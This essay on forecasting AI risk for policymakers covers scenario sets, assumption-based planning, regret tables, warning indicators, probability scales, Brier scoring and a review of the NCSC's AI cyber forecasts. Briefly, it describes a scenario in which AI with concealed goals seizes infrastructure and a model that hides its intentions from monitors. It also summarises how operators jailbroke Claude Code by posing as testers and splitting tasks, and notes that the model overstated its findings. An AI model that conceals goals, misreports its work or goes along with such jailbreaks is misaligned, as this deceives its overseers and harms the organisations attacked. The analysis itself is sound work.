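A single probability is likely to mislead when experts disagree about how the world works and nobody can test the assumption that divides them before the decision is due. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The worried group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones. The sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. Averaging the two figures gives about 12.5%, which neither group believes.

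Disagreement among experts about a threat's probability matters only if it affects the decision, and an analyst can check this by working out the best decision at both ends of the range of estimates. For example, a £10 million precaution that would prevent a £1 billion loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 1%. If the experts' estimates run from 2% to 25%, the minister should buy it whichever estimate is right. If they run from 0.1% to 25%, the right choice depends on whose model is correct, and a pooled figure of 5% would hide that.

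Discussion can resolve a disagreement caused by unshared evidence. But if the experts expect nothing before 2030 to change their estimates, more discussion will probably not help.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that, with frontier AI, "even the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated". An analyst who lists five possible outcomes and makes their probabilities add up to 100% has assigned zero probability to everything else. Adding a category for "something else" avoids that error, but nobody can say much about what probability it should have.

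### Ranges, and the evidence behind them

A range is often the simplest honest answer, provided the analyst explains what produces it. A minister learns little from "between 0.1% and 25%". If the analyst instead writes "about 0.1% if AI systems stay under their operators' control, and up to 25% if they do not", the minister can see what the disagreement is about and what to investigate.

Lohn goes further and separates the evidence for an outcome from the evidence against it. In his example, someone will roll a die after seeing only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The known star supports a "belief" of 1/6, or 17%, that a star will come up. Because the three hidden sides could also have stars, the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, or 67%. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would estimate a probability of 1/3. The gap between 17% and 67%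 measures ignorance, and seeing another side would shrink it.

The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. One expert who says 25% may have strong evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe. Another who says 25% may have almost no evidence, divided in the same proportion. Lohn's method gives catastrophe a plausibility of 25% based on the first expert's evidence and 99.7% based on the second's.

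The arithmetic is less helpful when analysts combine the judgments of several experts. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the remainder is instead evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief falls to 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn accepts that such rules can give strange results, and that these numbers may be no more accurate than ordinary probabilities. Plausibility also rises with ignorance, so someone who knew nothing about a subject would have to call every catastrophe in it 100% plausible. The most useful part of the proposal requires no mathematics. Customers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

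### Building a set of scenarios

A scenario describes a possible future in enough detail for someone to test a plan against it. Britain's main official AI scenarios are in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates the office's 2023 set. For the original set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five important and highly uncertain factors: the capability, safety and adoption of AI, access to it, and geopolitics. Taking two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

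The 2026 version treats job losses as a sixth factor and describes these futures:

- In Slow Burn, progress slows, organisations give AI limited autonomy, and security measures contain most harms.
- In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but downloadable models nearly match the best closed ones and malicious use spreads.
- In Augmented Growth, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, while allies agree on safety standards and the labour market adapts.
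- In Transformation Economy, AI is about as capable as in Augmented Growth, but two American companies dominate and many people lose their jobs.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical infrastructure.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but security is much worse in Open Frontier. An analyst who followed only the progress of the best models would miss the difference.

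The office suggests testing a policy against each scenario and then adding shocks. It gives the example of a policy that relies on AI systems passing safety checks, even though it may prove impossible to test a general-purpose system across all its uses. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for hospitals and care homes, but kept only the three with advanced AI. This was a reasonable way to look for pressure on the health service, but it cannot identify policies that would waste money if AI progress slowed.

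The full set of scenarios also has a limited range, since even the lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. The office replaced a 2023 scenario called AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because it thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. That seems right, but it is a judgement about likelihood, which the office had put outside the scope of its work. The office made another such judgement when it wrote that it expected the frontier market to remain highly concentrated, which implies that Open Frontier is one of the less likely futures. An explicit ranking by likelihood, even a rough one, would serve readers better.

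RAND has used scenarios to rehearse decisions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played the most senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Based on another exercise, about AI and biology, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) proposes closer monitoring of how capabilities spread, better biological surveillance and more intelligence work. Exercises like these can show what officials would want to know in a crisis, but they provide no evidence about how likely one is.

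### Looking for the assumptions in a plan

Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan. RAND researchers developed it for the US Army, whose planners had been extending current trends into a single most likely future. That approach looked unsafe after the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. An assumption is important if its failure would require the organisation to change the plan significantly.

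The method has five steps. In an invented example, a health ministry in early 2026 gives itself until the end of 2028 to replace hospitals' old computers.

1. The planners identify the important assumptions. This plan assumes that, until the work is finished, criminals will be unable to download a model as good at hacking as the leading closed ones.
2. They look for plausible events that could make an assumption fail in that time. A developer might publish a model's weights, or a thief might steal them.
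3. They define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption weakening. One would be a downloadable model matching, in a government test, a closed model less than a year old.
4. They choose shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true. The government could press developers to protect their weights and delay risky releases.
5. They choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Hospitals could keep backups offline and practise working without computers.

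The assumption would have failed within the year, when Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched a closed model released in June, became available to download. British officials would have had little influence over its Chinese developer, so the hospitals would have depended on their hedging actions.

The first step, identifying a plan's assumptions, is difficult. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. An outsider may notice these more easily than the people who wrote the plan. Dewar and colleagues also warn that the method cannot replace creative thinking, and that following one plan over time cannot prove that it works without a rival plan for comparison. Their evidence that the method succeeded was that planners found it useful, which is a fairly weak test.

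### Choosing a policy that works in several futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, is a method for finding a policy that performs acceptably across many futures rather than best in one. Analysts and customers first agree on the options and on what would count as failure. The analysts then use a computer to simulate each option under many combinations of assumptions. They look for the combinations in which an option fails, improve the option and run the simulations again.

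RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using this approach to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, emphasises using several models, learning over time and deliberating with the people affected. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post, proposes applying the approach to AI by generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for the one to three most likely. This is difficult because the simulations need equations linking policies to results, and nobody has a model of AI and society comparable to the long-tested models climate researchers use. An error in a shared equation would affect every simulation, so running more of them would not correct it.

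A small version of the idea fits in a table. A policy's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that future. The invented figures below show the total cost of protecting hospitals and repairing the damage from attacks, in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI progress slows | AI progress continues | AI progress accelerates | Largest regret |
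|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 (0) | 200 (60) | 900 (600) | 600 |
| Patch and back up | 120 (100) | 140 (0) | 450 (150) | 150 |
| Rebuild the networks | 240 (220) | 250 (110) | 300 (0) | 220 |

Patching and backing up has the smallest maximum regret. It is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but in the other two it is at most £150 million worse than the best policy.

The choice depends heavily on which futures are in the table. If a sceptic removes the one in which progress accelerates, the largest regrets become £60 million for waiting, £100 million for patching and £220 million for rebuilding, so waiting wins. Someone else might restore that future and add a more extreme one, in which attackers disable every hospital at once and the costs are £4 billion with waiting, £2.5 billion with patching and £1 billion with rebuilding. Rebuilding then wins, with a maximum regret of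 £220 million compared with £1.5 billion for patching, even though nobody has said how likely the extreme future is.

An extreme scenario has this effect only if the policies perform differently in it. If every hospital lost £4 billion's worth of services whatever the ministry did, all three regrets would be zero and patching would still be the best choice. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from an expert workshop, urges governments to prepare for the full range of AI futures, including superintelligence within five years. For each extreme future, an analyst should first ask whether the choice of policy would change the outcome.

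Adding a policy can also change which one the rule selects. Consider a fourth option that costs £500 million if progress slows or continues, but only £100 million if it accelerates. Its maximum regret is £480 million, so the rule would not select it. But adding it raises the regret of patching to £350 million if progress accelerates, and the rule then selects rebuilding. Analysts should therefore settle the lists of policies and futures before calculating any costs, and tell the customer which policy or future the result depends on.

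Probabilities can still help at this stage, even if nobody can defend a precise one. If the first two futures in the original table are equally likely, patching has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of acceleration is between about 4% and 43%. Experts who disagree about the exact chance might still agree that it falls in that range.

### Indicators and warning

An indicator is an observable event that would make a threat more or less probable. Analysts choose indicators in advance because, once something has happened, they can usually make it fit what they already believed. A good indicator also distinguishes between possible futures. Growing use of AI is a poor one, since adoption rises in all five of the Government Office for Science's scenarios. The gap between downloadable and closed models is a better indicator. The office put it at about three months in June 2026, and it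 grows to around 18 months in the Transformation Economy scenario but narrows in Open Frontier.

An indicator's threshold has to be clear enough that two people would agree on whether events had crossed it. "A downloadable model completes a named simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts" is clear enough, while "models become much better at hacking" is too vague. The warning must also arrive early enough to act on. If a hospital needs 18 months to replace its computers and downloadable models trail closed ones by five months, even an indicator based on the best closed model comes too late. The analyst would need an earlier sign, such as a steep rise in the number of steps that models complete before they fail. The Federation of American Scientists calls for indicators of changes in AI's overall direction, including how far AI is automating its own research and development.

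When an indicator appears, analysts can calculate how much to revise their estimate of a threat's probability. Suppose they had estimated it at 5%, and the indicator is eight times as likely to appear when the threat is real as when it is not. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by eight gives 8 to 19, a probability of 8/27, or about 30%.

The answer is not higher because most cases are not real threats. Suppose that five of 100 similar cases are real. If the indicator appears in 80% of the real cases and 10% of the others, it will correctly flag four and wrongly flag nine or ten, so about seven in ten alarms will be false. The absence of the indicator lowers the probability from 5% to about 1%. An indicator that appeared in only 40% of real cases and 5% of others would still be eight times as common when the threat was real, but its absence would lower the probability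 only to about 3%.

Two independent indicators of this strength would raise the probability from 5% to 77%. If the second were only circular reporting of the first, the probability should rise only to 30%.

The two groups would still disagree after updating. The same indicator would raise the estimate of Lohn's sceptics from 0.1% to 0.8% and that of the worried group from 25% to 73%. But both groups can agree beforehand on how strong the evidence would be, which gives them something to investigate together.

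Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost must not result from an attempt to mislead. A gang could boast about tools it does not have, and a state could hide a model's best results. In Take-Off, the AI systems conceal their goals, so an indicator based on a model's statements about its intentions would fail in the future where it mattered most.

### False alarms

It can be right to warn even when most warnings are false. Suppose that responding to a warning costs a hospital £2 million and would prevent a £20 million loss if the attack came. The response is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so a 30% chance of attack easily justifies it. But the hospital's managers will remember that seven times out of ten they prepared for an attack that never came. If they eventually respond to only half the warnings, the real ones lose half their value.

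A stricter indicator would reduce the number of false alarms. One that appeared in 50% of real cases and 2% of others would raise a 5% probability to 57%, but it would miss half of the real threats instead of a fifth. No level of strictness avoids both kinds of error, and the customer should choose the balance between them because the customer bears the consequences. Analysts can make false alarms less disruptive by agreeing on a staged response. A weak signal might lead only to more collection, a stronger one to extra checks on backups, and only the strongest to shutting down parts of a network. Analysts should also tell customers in advance roughly how many false alarms to expect.

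The House Intelligence Committee wants US agencies to move from warning about single events to recognising patterns, particularly in sabotage, cyber operations and other hostile acts short of war. It accepts that this means lowering the standard of proof about a foreign government's plans. Agencies might then detect a campaign earlier, but they would also accuse some governments of campaigns that did not exist. With AI, analysts might mistake several unrelated uses of the same popular model for one coordinated operation.

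### The "Black Swan" recommendation

The committee made that proposal on 31 August 2026, in its review of the 9/11 Commission's report. The commission had blamed a "failure of imagination". Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the committee that AI presents a similar challenge. He said that before the attacks, the government had not taken seriously a threat that did not fit its categories, and had not connected information scattered across institutions. AI is now advancing faster than institutions are adapting, he said, and private companies hold the most important information.

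The commission wanted agencies to make imagination routine by using red teams, whose members think and act like an adversary, and by developing sets of indicators for possible attacks. This is sensible advice, but a lack of imagination was only part of the problem in 2001, because several people wrote warnings that others did not follow up. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) recalls that the president received a briefing in August 2001 titled "Bin Laden Determined To Attack Inside the United States". An agent in Arizona had warned FBI headquarters that al-Qaeda members were training at local flight schools. The CIA and FBI also missed four chances that year to resume their search for two of the hijackers.

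The eleventh of the committee's 20 recommendations is to address "Black Swan" risks from AI. The committee describes terrorists using frontier models to carry out more destructive attacks, for example with a biological weapon. It asks agencies and policymakers to consider carefully how to prevent this, and tells the agencies to adopt AI faster themselves. The most concrete proposal here is to invest in secure AI tools for collection, analysis and warning. The recommendation sets no indicators, thresholds or deadlines, and Gizmodo's writer wondered what specific measure could prevent a disaster.

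"Black swan" is a poor label for this risk. Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the term for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme effect and seems explicable only afterwards. The committee, however, named and described this risk, and linked it to the commission's own concern about terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. It also wrote that AI amplifies existing risks. Experts have already estimated the risk of AI-enabled epidemics, though their estimates are uncertain.

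Besides general preparations, a known risk needs an official responsible for it, indicators and a deadline. Calling the risk a black swan gives officials an excuse for neglecting these, because nobody expects them to foresee a black swan. Defenders of the label can point out that surprise depends on the observer, and that an attack might take a route nobody has considered, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. But a recommendation about unknown routes would concentrate on preparations that help whatever the cause, such as spare hospital capacity and rapid detection of disease.

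### Scenarios or numbers?

Many forecasters distrust scenarios because nobody can show that they were wrong. The Government Office for Science, for example, states that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each, so almost anything that happens by 2030 will resemble part of the set. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argues that, even for events with no clear precedent, probabilities communicate more than vague language, let readers follow changes of opinion and show who tends to be right. Officials who don't state a probability still imply one when they act. A minister who pays for offline backups, for instance, is treating the threat as likely enough to justify the cost.

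The opposing complaint is that numbers make guesses look more reliable than they are. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI is too unlike past events for anyone to estimate its probability from them, and that no theory is good enough to provide an estimate instead. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* generally favours quantifying uncertainty, but still describes a structural difference between the probability of a bridge collapse and that of an AI catastrophe. The caveats also tend to disappear as a figure moves up through a government, so a minister who hears "5%" cannot tell whether it came from records of many similar events or from the opinions of a few people.

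Both complaints are fair, but they apply to different claims. The case against estimating the probability of extinction does not apply to questions that events will soon settle, such as whether a downloadable model will pass a particular hacking test by next June. The complaint about scenarios is much weaker if the people who write them also commit to such predictions.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus, turns this into a procedure. A team writes scenarios, identifies what drives each one and lists the signals that would accompany it. The team then turns the signals into questions with definite answers, prioritizing those whose answers would be most informative. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the team revises the scenarios as the forecasts change and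 the answers become known.

For Open Frontier, one question might be whether a downloadable model will match the best closed model's hacking score within three months of the closed model's release. An 80% forecast can turn out to be badly wrong, and so can the claim that such a match would be a sign of Open Frontier. But nobody can score the link between these small questions and a large one, such as whether criminals will use the models to attack hospitals.

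## Stating likelihood and confidence, and checking the judgement later

A British or American analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 30% will usually write "unlikely" in the finished paper, and the policymaker has to work out what that means. The wording matters again a year or two later, when someone tries to check how good the judgement was. A judgement is fairly easy to check if it gives a clear event, a probability and a date, but many published judgements about AI lack at least one of these.

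### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

Sherman Kent, the historian who went on to lead the CIA's estimates office, ran into this problem in 1951. The office had told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

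In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed that analysts use only a few terms and give each one a number with a margin. "Probable", for instance, would mean 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for probability and letters for the analyst's confidence in the sources. According to a paper from the US government's National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024), the agency discontinued the trial, although some of its papers continued to give chances out of ten.

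### The British and American scales

Britain and the United States now each have an official scale. Britain's is in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the American one is in ODNI's directive on analytic standards, ICD 203.

| British term | British range | American term | American range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1% to 5% |
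| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20% to 45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45% to 55% |
| Likely, probable | About 55% to 75% | Likely, probable | 55% to 80% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95% to 99% |

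The scales differ most on "unlikely". An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, which sounds much more worrying. Two allied services could therefore agree on the probability but seem to disagree, or both write "unlikely" when one means 25% and the other 45%.

The meaning of "unlikely" has also changed within Britain. *Assessing Assessments*, by Hetherington and Dear, reprints an older Ministry of Defence scale on which the word meant 15% to 20%. Anyone checking an old assessment needs the scale in force when the analysts wrote it.

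The British scale has six gaps of about five points each, so nearly a third of all probabilities, including an exactly even chance, have no term. The gaps probably save some argument, because an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to choose the term above or below but does not have to defend an exact boundary. They do the most harm at the low end. An analyst who believes that a £1 billion loss has a 7% chance must choose a term that stops at about 5% or one that starts at about 10%. The expected loss is £70 million, but the minister may plan for £50 million or £100 million. The American ranges have no gaps, but they share end points, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

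Neither the British nor the American scale suits rare disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and epidemics, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed a certain test. On the British scale both figures are a "remote chance", although one is five times the other, and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%. For threats this rare, analysts need to write a number, such as "about three in a thousand".

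### Analytic confidence

Probability is how likely an event is, and analytic confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that estimate. PHIA rates confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the information, how rigorously analysts have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Analysts should add a short statement explaining where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it.

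Two invented judgements show the difference:

- It is likely that a certain foreign laboratory will release a model by next June that can break into an ordinary office network without help. Analysts have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on one source and the laboratory has changed its plans twice this year.
- There is a remote chance that a ransomware gang will train its own frontier model from scratch by the end of next year. Analysts have high confidence in this judgement, because the cost of the chips and electricity is well established and several independent sources agree that no gang has anything close to that much money.

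A minister could reasonably delay a decision about the laboratory for a few weeks while collectors look for another source, but waiting for more evidence about the gang would probably achieve nothing.

Readers who discount a probability because it carries low confidence may count the same doubt twice. Suppose a release by the laboratory is 97% likely if the source is telling the truth about its plans and 50% likely if not, and the source is as likely to be truthful as not. The overall probability is about 74%, or "likely", which already includes the doubt about the source. Analysts add the low confidence rating to warn the minister that the estimate could soon jump to 97% or fall to 50%.

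This is also why some combinations of likelihood and confidence make little sense. NIU gives the example of analysts who write that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, and that they have low confidence in this. Evidence weak enough to warrant low confidence cannot support near-certainty.

Kent's article did not discuss confidence ratings, and American agencies seldom used explicit ones before 2002, when the flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons included confidence levels without explaining them. Customers later complained about sentences that combined confidence with likelihood. Someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" may easily think an attack is very likely. ODNI has banned such sentences since 2015, but NIU found that the confusion continued and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence for most papers.

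AI will make that habit worse, because the subject is so volatile that most forecasts about it deserve a low or moderate confidence rating. A rating that is nearly always the same gives the customer little help. The explanatory statement is more useful, because a minister who reads "This could change if a downloadable model matches the best closed ones" knows what to watch for.

### What readers understand

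Official scales work only if readers apply them, and experiments suggest that many do not. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), David Mandel and Daniel Irwin gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers or both. Participants' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning with numbers than with words alone, and adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

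In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale on 924 people. When the text gave the range in brackets after each term, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they had no guide. A table that readers could open with a click did not help much. The NCSC's papers of 2024 and 2025 print the yardstick once near the beginning and then use words alone. Many readers therefore probably rely on their own sense of "unlikely".

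These experiments did not test ministers, who read such papers regularly and may learn the scale. Hetherington and Dear think that commanders and analysts who work together come to understand the terms in the same way, but that this is less likely across a large international coalition. It is less likely still among the hospital managers and company directors who read a public warning about AI.

Journalists can also change the likelihood when they report a judgement. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported a judgement of "highly likely" under a headline that used "likely", which on the yardstick lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. Officials also use terms that are not on the yardstick. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" that cyber incidents would rise to unprecedented numbers in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK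 faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Such wording is normal in a speech, but because "real prospect" has no defined probability and "coming months" has no end date, nobody can later say whether Horne was right.

### Why the services keep using words

PHIA uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. But the yardstick already defines "unlikely" as about 25% to 35%, so printing that range beside the word would not make the judgement more precise. Analysts can also express more doubt with numbers than with words. An analyst who cannot narrow the chance beyond 10% to 60% can write that range, but no single yardstick term covers it.

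Rounding probabilities also seems to lose useful information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the IARPA tournament to match common verbal terms, including those the American agencies use, and found that this consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss extended beyond extreme probabilities and questions about the near future. But the tournament's questions had clear answers within about a year, so the case for fine distinctions is weaker for a forecast about AI in 2030.

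There is better evidence for a different worry, that numbers affect the people who produce them. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser ran survey experiments with national security professionals for *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Those who estimated probabilities were more overconfident when they used numbers, particularly if they were already poor forecasters. But those who received numbers as decision makers became less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared.

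Some practitioners think that even seven terms are too many. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage of them used the official scale. The analyst proposed four broader bands. Friedman's results suggest that broader bands would make estimates somewhat less accurate, although a precise scale has little value if analysts ignore it.

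In *Words or Numbers?* (2021), Mandeep Dhami and Mandel reviewed the research and favoured numbers. They accepted that numbers are harder to elicit and that some readers misunderstand them, but argued that training can reduce both problems, whereas words are inherently vague. For papers on AI, a sensible compromise is to print the range beside each key judgement and keep the analyst's number on file, as the Canadian analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study did.

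### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an analyst gave an event a 30% chance and it happens. The score is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. A colleague who said 50% scores 0.25. If the event does not happen, the analyst who said 30% scores only 0.09, and the colleague again scores 0.25. (The IARPA tournament also counted the forecast for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score.)

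Analysts do best on this measure by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is 30%, an analyst who says 30% can expect an average score of 0.21. Saying 10% to sound decisive, or 50% to sound cautious, worsens the expected score to 0.25.

A verbal judgement has a range of possible scores. If an event that British analysts called "unlikely" happens, the score lies between 0.42 and 0.56, depending on which probability the analysts had in mind. On the American scale it lies between 0.30 and 0.64. A reviewer can use the midpoint, but using the analysts' private numbers would be fairer to them.

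A reviewer can learn little about an analyst's accuracy from one outcome. An analyst who gives each of ten unrelated events a 30% chance should expect about three to happen, so one of them happening does not show that the analyst was wrong. If a rival had given that event a 70% chance, it would be only 2.3 times as likely on the rival's estimate, which is weak evidence about who forecasts better. The reviewer can learn more from all ten events together, because six or more would happen only about one time in 20 if the 30% estimates were right.

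That calculation assumes the events are independent, but the events in AI forecasts often are not. Ten judgements in the same paper may all depend on how quickly models improve. If progress suddenly speeds up, most of them could turn out wrong for the same reason, and the reviewer would have learned about one mistake rather than ten.

An average score also favours analysts who stick to safe subjects. An analyst who gives nine events a 97% chance and a tenth a 30% chance averages 0.05 if all ten happen. Leaving out the difficult tenth judgement would improve the average to 0.0009 but help the customer less. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, so reviewers should compare analysts only on the same questions.

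About a decade ago, Hetherington and Dear, who both served in British military intelligence, complained that nobody there recorded how often predictions came true. They also noted that a warning may lead to action that prevents the event. If a hospital installs updates because of a warning and then suffers no attack, that doesn't show the warning was mistaken. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the customer did as well as what happened.

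### The NCSC's forecasts of January 2024

The National Cyber Security Centre's two papers on AI make a good test because they are public, use the yardstick and cover periods that have largely passed. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 paper, described it as a declassified intelligence assessment. The first paper, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the two years from January 2024.

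The NCSC forecast that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". The forecast has a date and a probability, and the public record of 2024 does not clearly contradict it. If the forecast was correct, its Brier score is 0.09, using the midpoint of the probability range for "unlikely". But the NCSC did not define "more advanced", and its only example was advanced malware generation, so a determined critic could still dispute the result.

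The main forecast, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, is hard to check. The NCSC counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024, 204 in the following year and, according to Constantin, 80 in the year to August 2026. These counts do not isolate the effect of AI, because they also depend on how the NCSC classifies incidents, how many victims report them and how well organisations defend themselves. To score the forecast, someone would have to estimate how many attacks there would have been without AI.

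The NCSC named an indicator, which many assessments fail to do. It wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would show that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. This is a poor indicator because a larger number of criminals could produce the same increases without AI. Evidence from inside the attacks, such as logs of what a model did, would be a better way to tell whether AI was the cause.

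The paper also has a table of expected uplift for three groups of attackers. For example, the table lists "minimal uplift" for highly capable states in lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others on the same network). The labels have no units or probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score, but later evidence can still make them more or less plausible.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

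The most relevant evidence came in November 2025, two months before that forecast period ended, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report describes an operation that Anthropic had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

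The operators got the model to help by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. The model then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, such as to approve moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

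This evidence makes the prediction of "minimal uplift" in lateral movement look doubtful but does not refute it, because a skilled group might have done the same things more slowly by hand. The evidence also comes from one company describing the misuse of its own product.

The model also overstated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which was close to what the NCSC had forecast six months earlier.

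### The forecasts of May 2025

The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed "to 2027". The forecast is in the body of the paper, not among the key judgements, so a busy customer could have missed it. The NCSC then stated, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". A reader could easily take that as a certainty, although "unlikely" allows up to about a one in three chance that such attacks will be developed by then.

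The forecast is hard to score because its terms are ambiguous. "Developed" could mean that somebody has built a system with this ability, or that a hostile group has used one. "Advanced" could describe the methods or the difficulty of the target. The deadline could be the start or the end of 2027.

If the test is whether such a system exists, the evidence of 2026 probably counts against the NCSC's forecast. Mythos Preview completed a whole simulated attack in April, and by December a downloadable model had done the same on a better-defended network. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents entered a real company's systems without a person directing them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. The models mostly got in by basic means,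 such as reusing exposed passwords, so there is some doubt about whether the attacks were "advanced". On this reading, the forecast scores 0.49 at the midpoint.

If the test is whether a hostile group has carried out such an attack, the forecast has not been proved wrong as of early December 2026. The campaign Anthropic disclosed was highly automated, but people still made its most important decisions. If no such attack occurs before the forecast expires, it will score 0.09. A customer deciding how to defend a hospital would care more about whether an attack has happened, while an official deciding whether to restrict a new model would care more about whether the capability exists. The NCSC could have avoided the ambiguity by forecasting the two separately.

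The NCSC warned in the same paper that "technical surprise is likely". Like the UK government's 2023 prediction of unanticipated threats, this is too vague to score, but it does not contradict the forecast about automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a surprise was 65%, and the chance of full automation was 40% with a surprise and 10% without one. The overall chance of automation would be about 30%, which is "unlikely". If the chance of automation with a surprise was 60% instead, the overall chance would be about 43%, a "realistic possibility". Readers could not tell how far the NCSC had taken surprise into account.

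The general warning about surprise seems to have served as a confidence rating, which the public paper does not give. But the warning applies equally to every judgement. If the paper had rated the automation forecast as low confidence and explained that one unexpected model could overturn it, readers would have known which judgement was fragile.

The table covers a selection of the paper's other forecasts.

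| Forecast to 2027 | NCSC's term | Can anyone score it? | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers use AI automation to evade detection and work at scale | Highly likely | Yes, with an agreed definition of scale | Supported on scale by the 2025 espionage campaign |
| AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws is the most significant development | Highly likely | Only by asking a panel of experts | Looks right, given Mythos Preview and record numbers of repairs |
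| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Yes | Has not happened |
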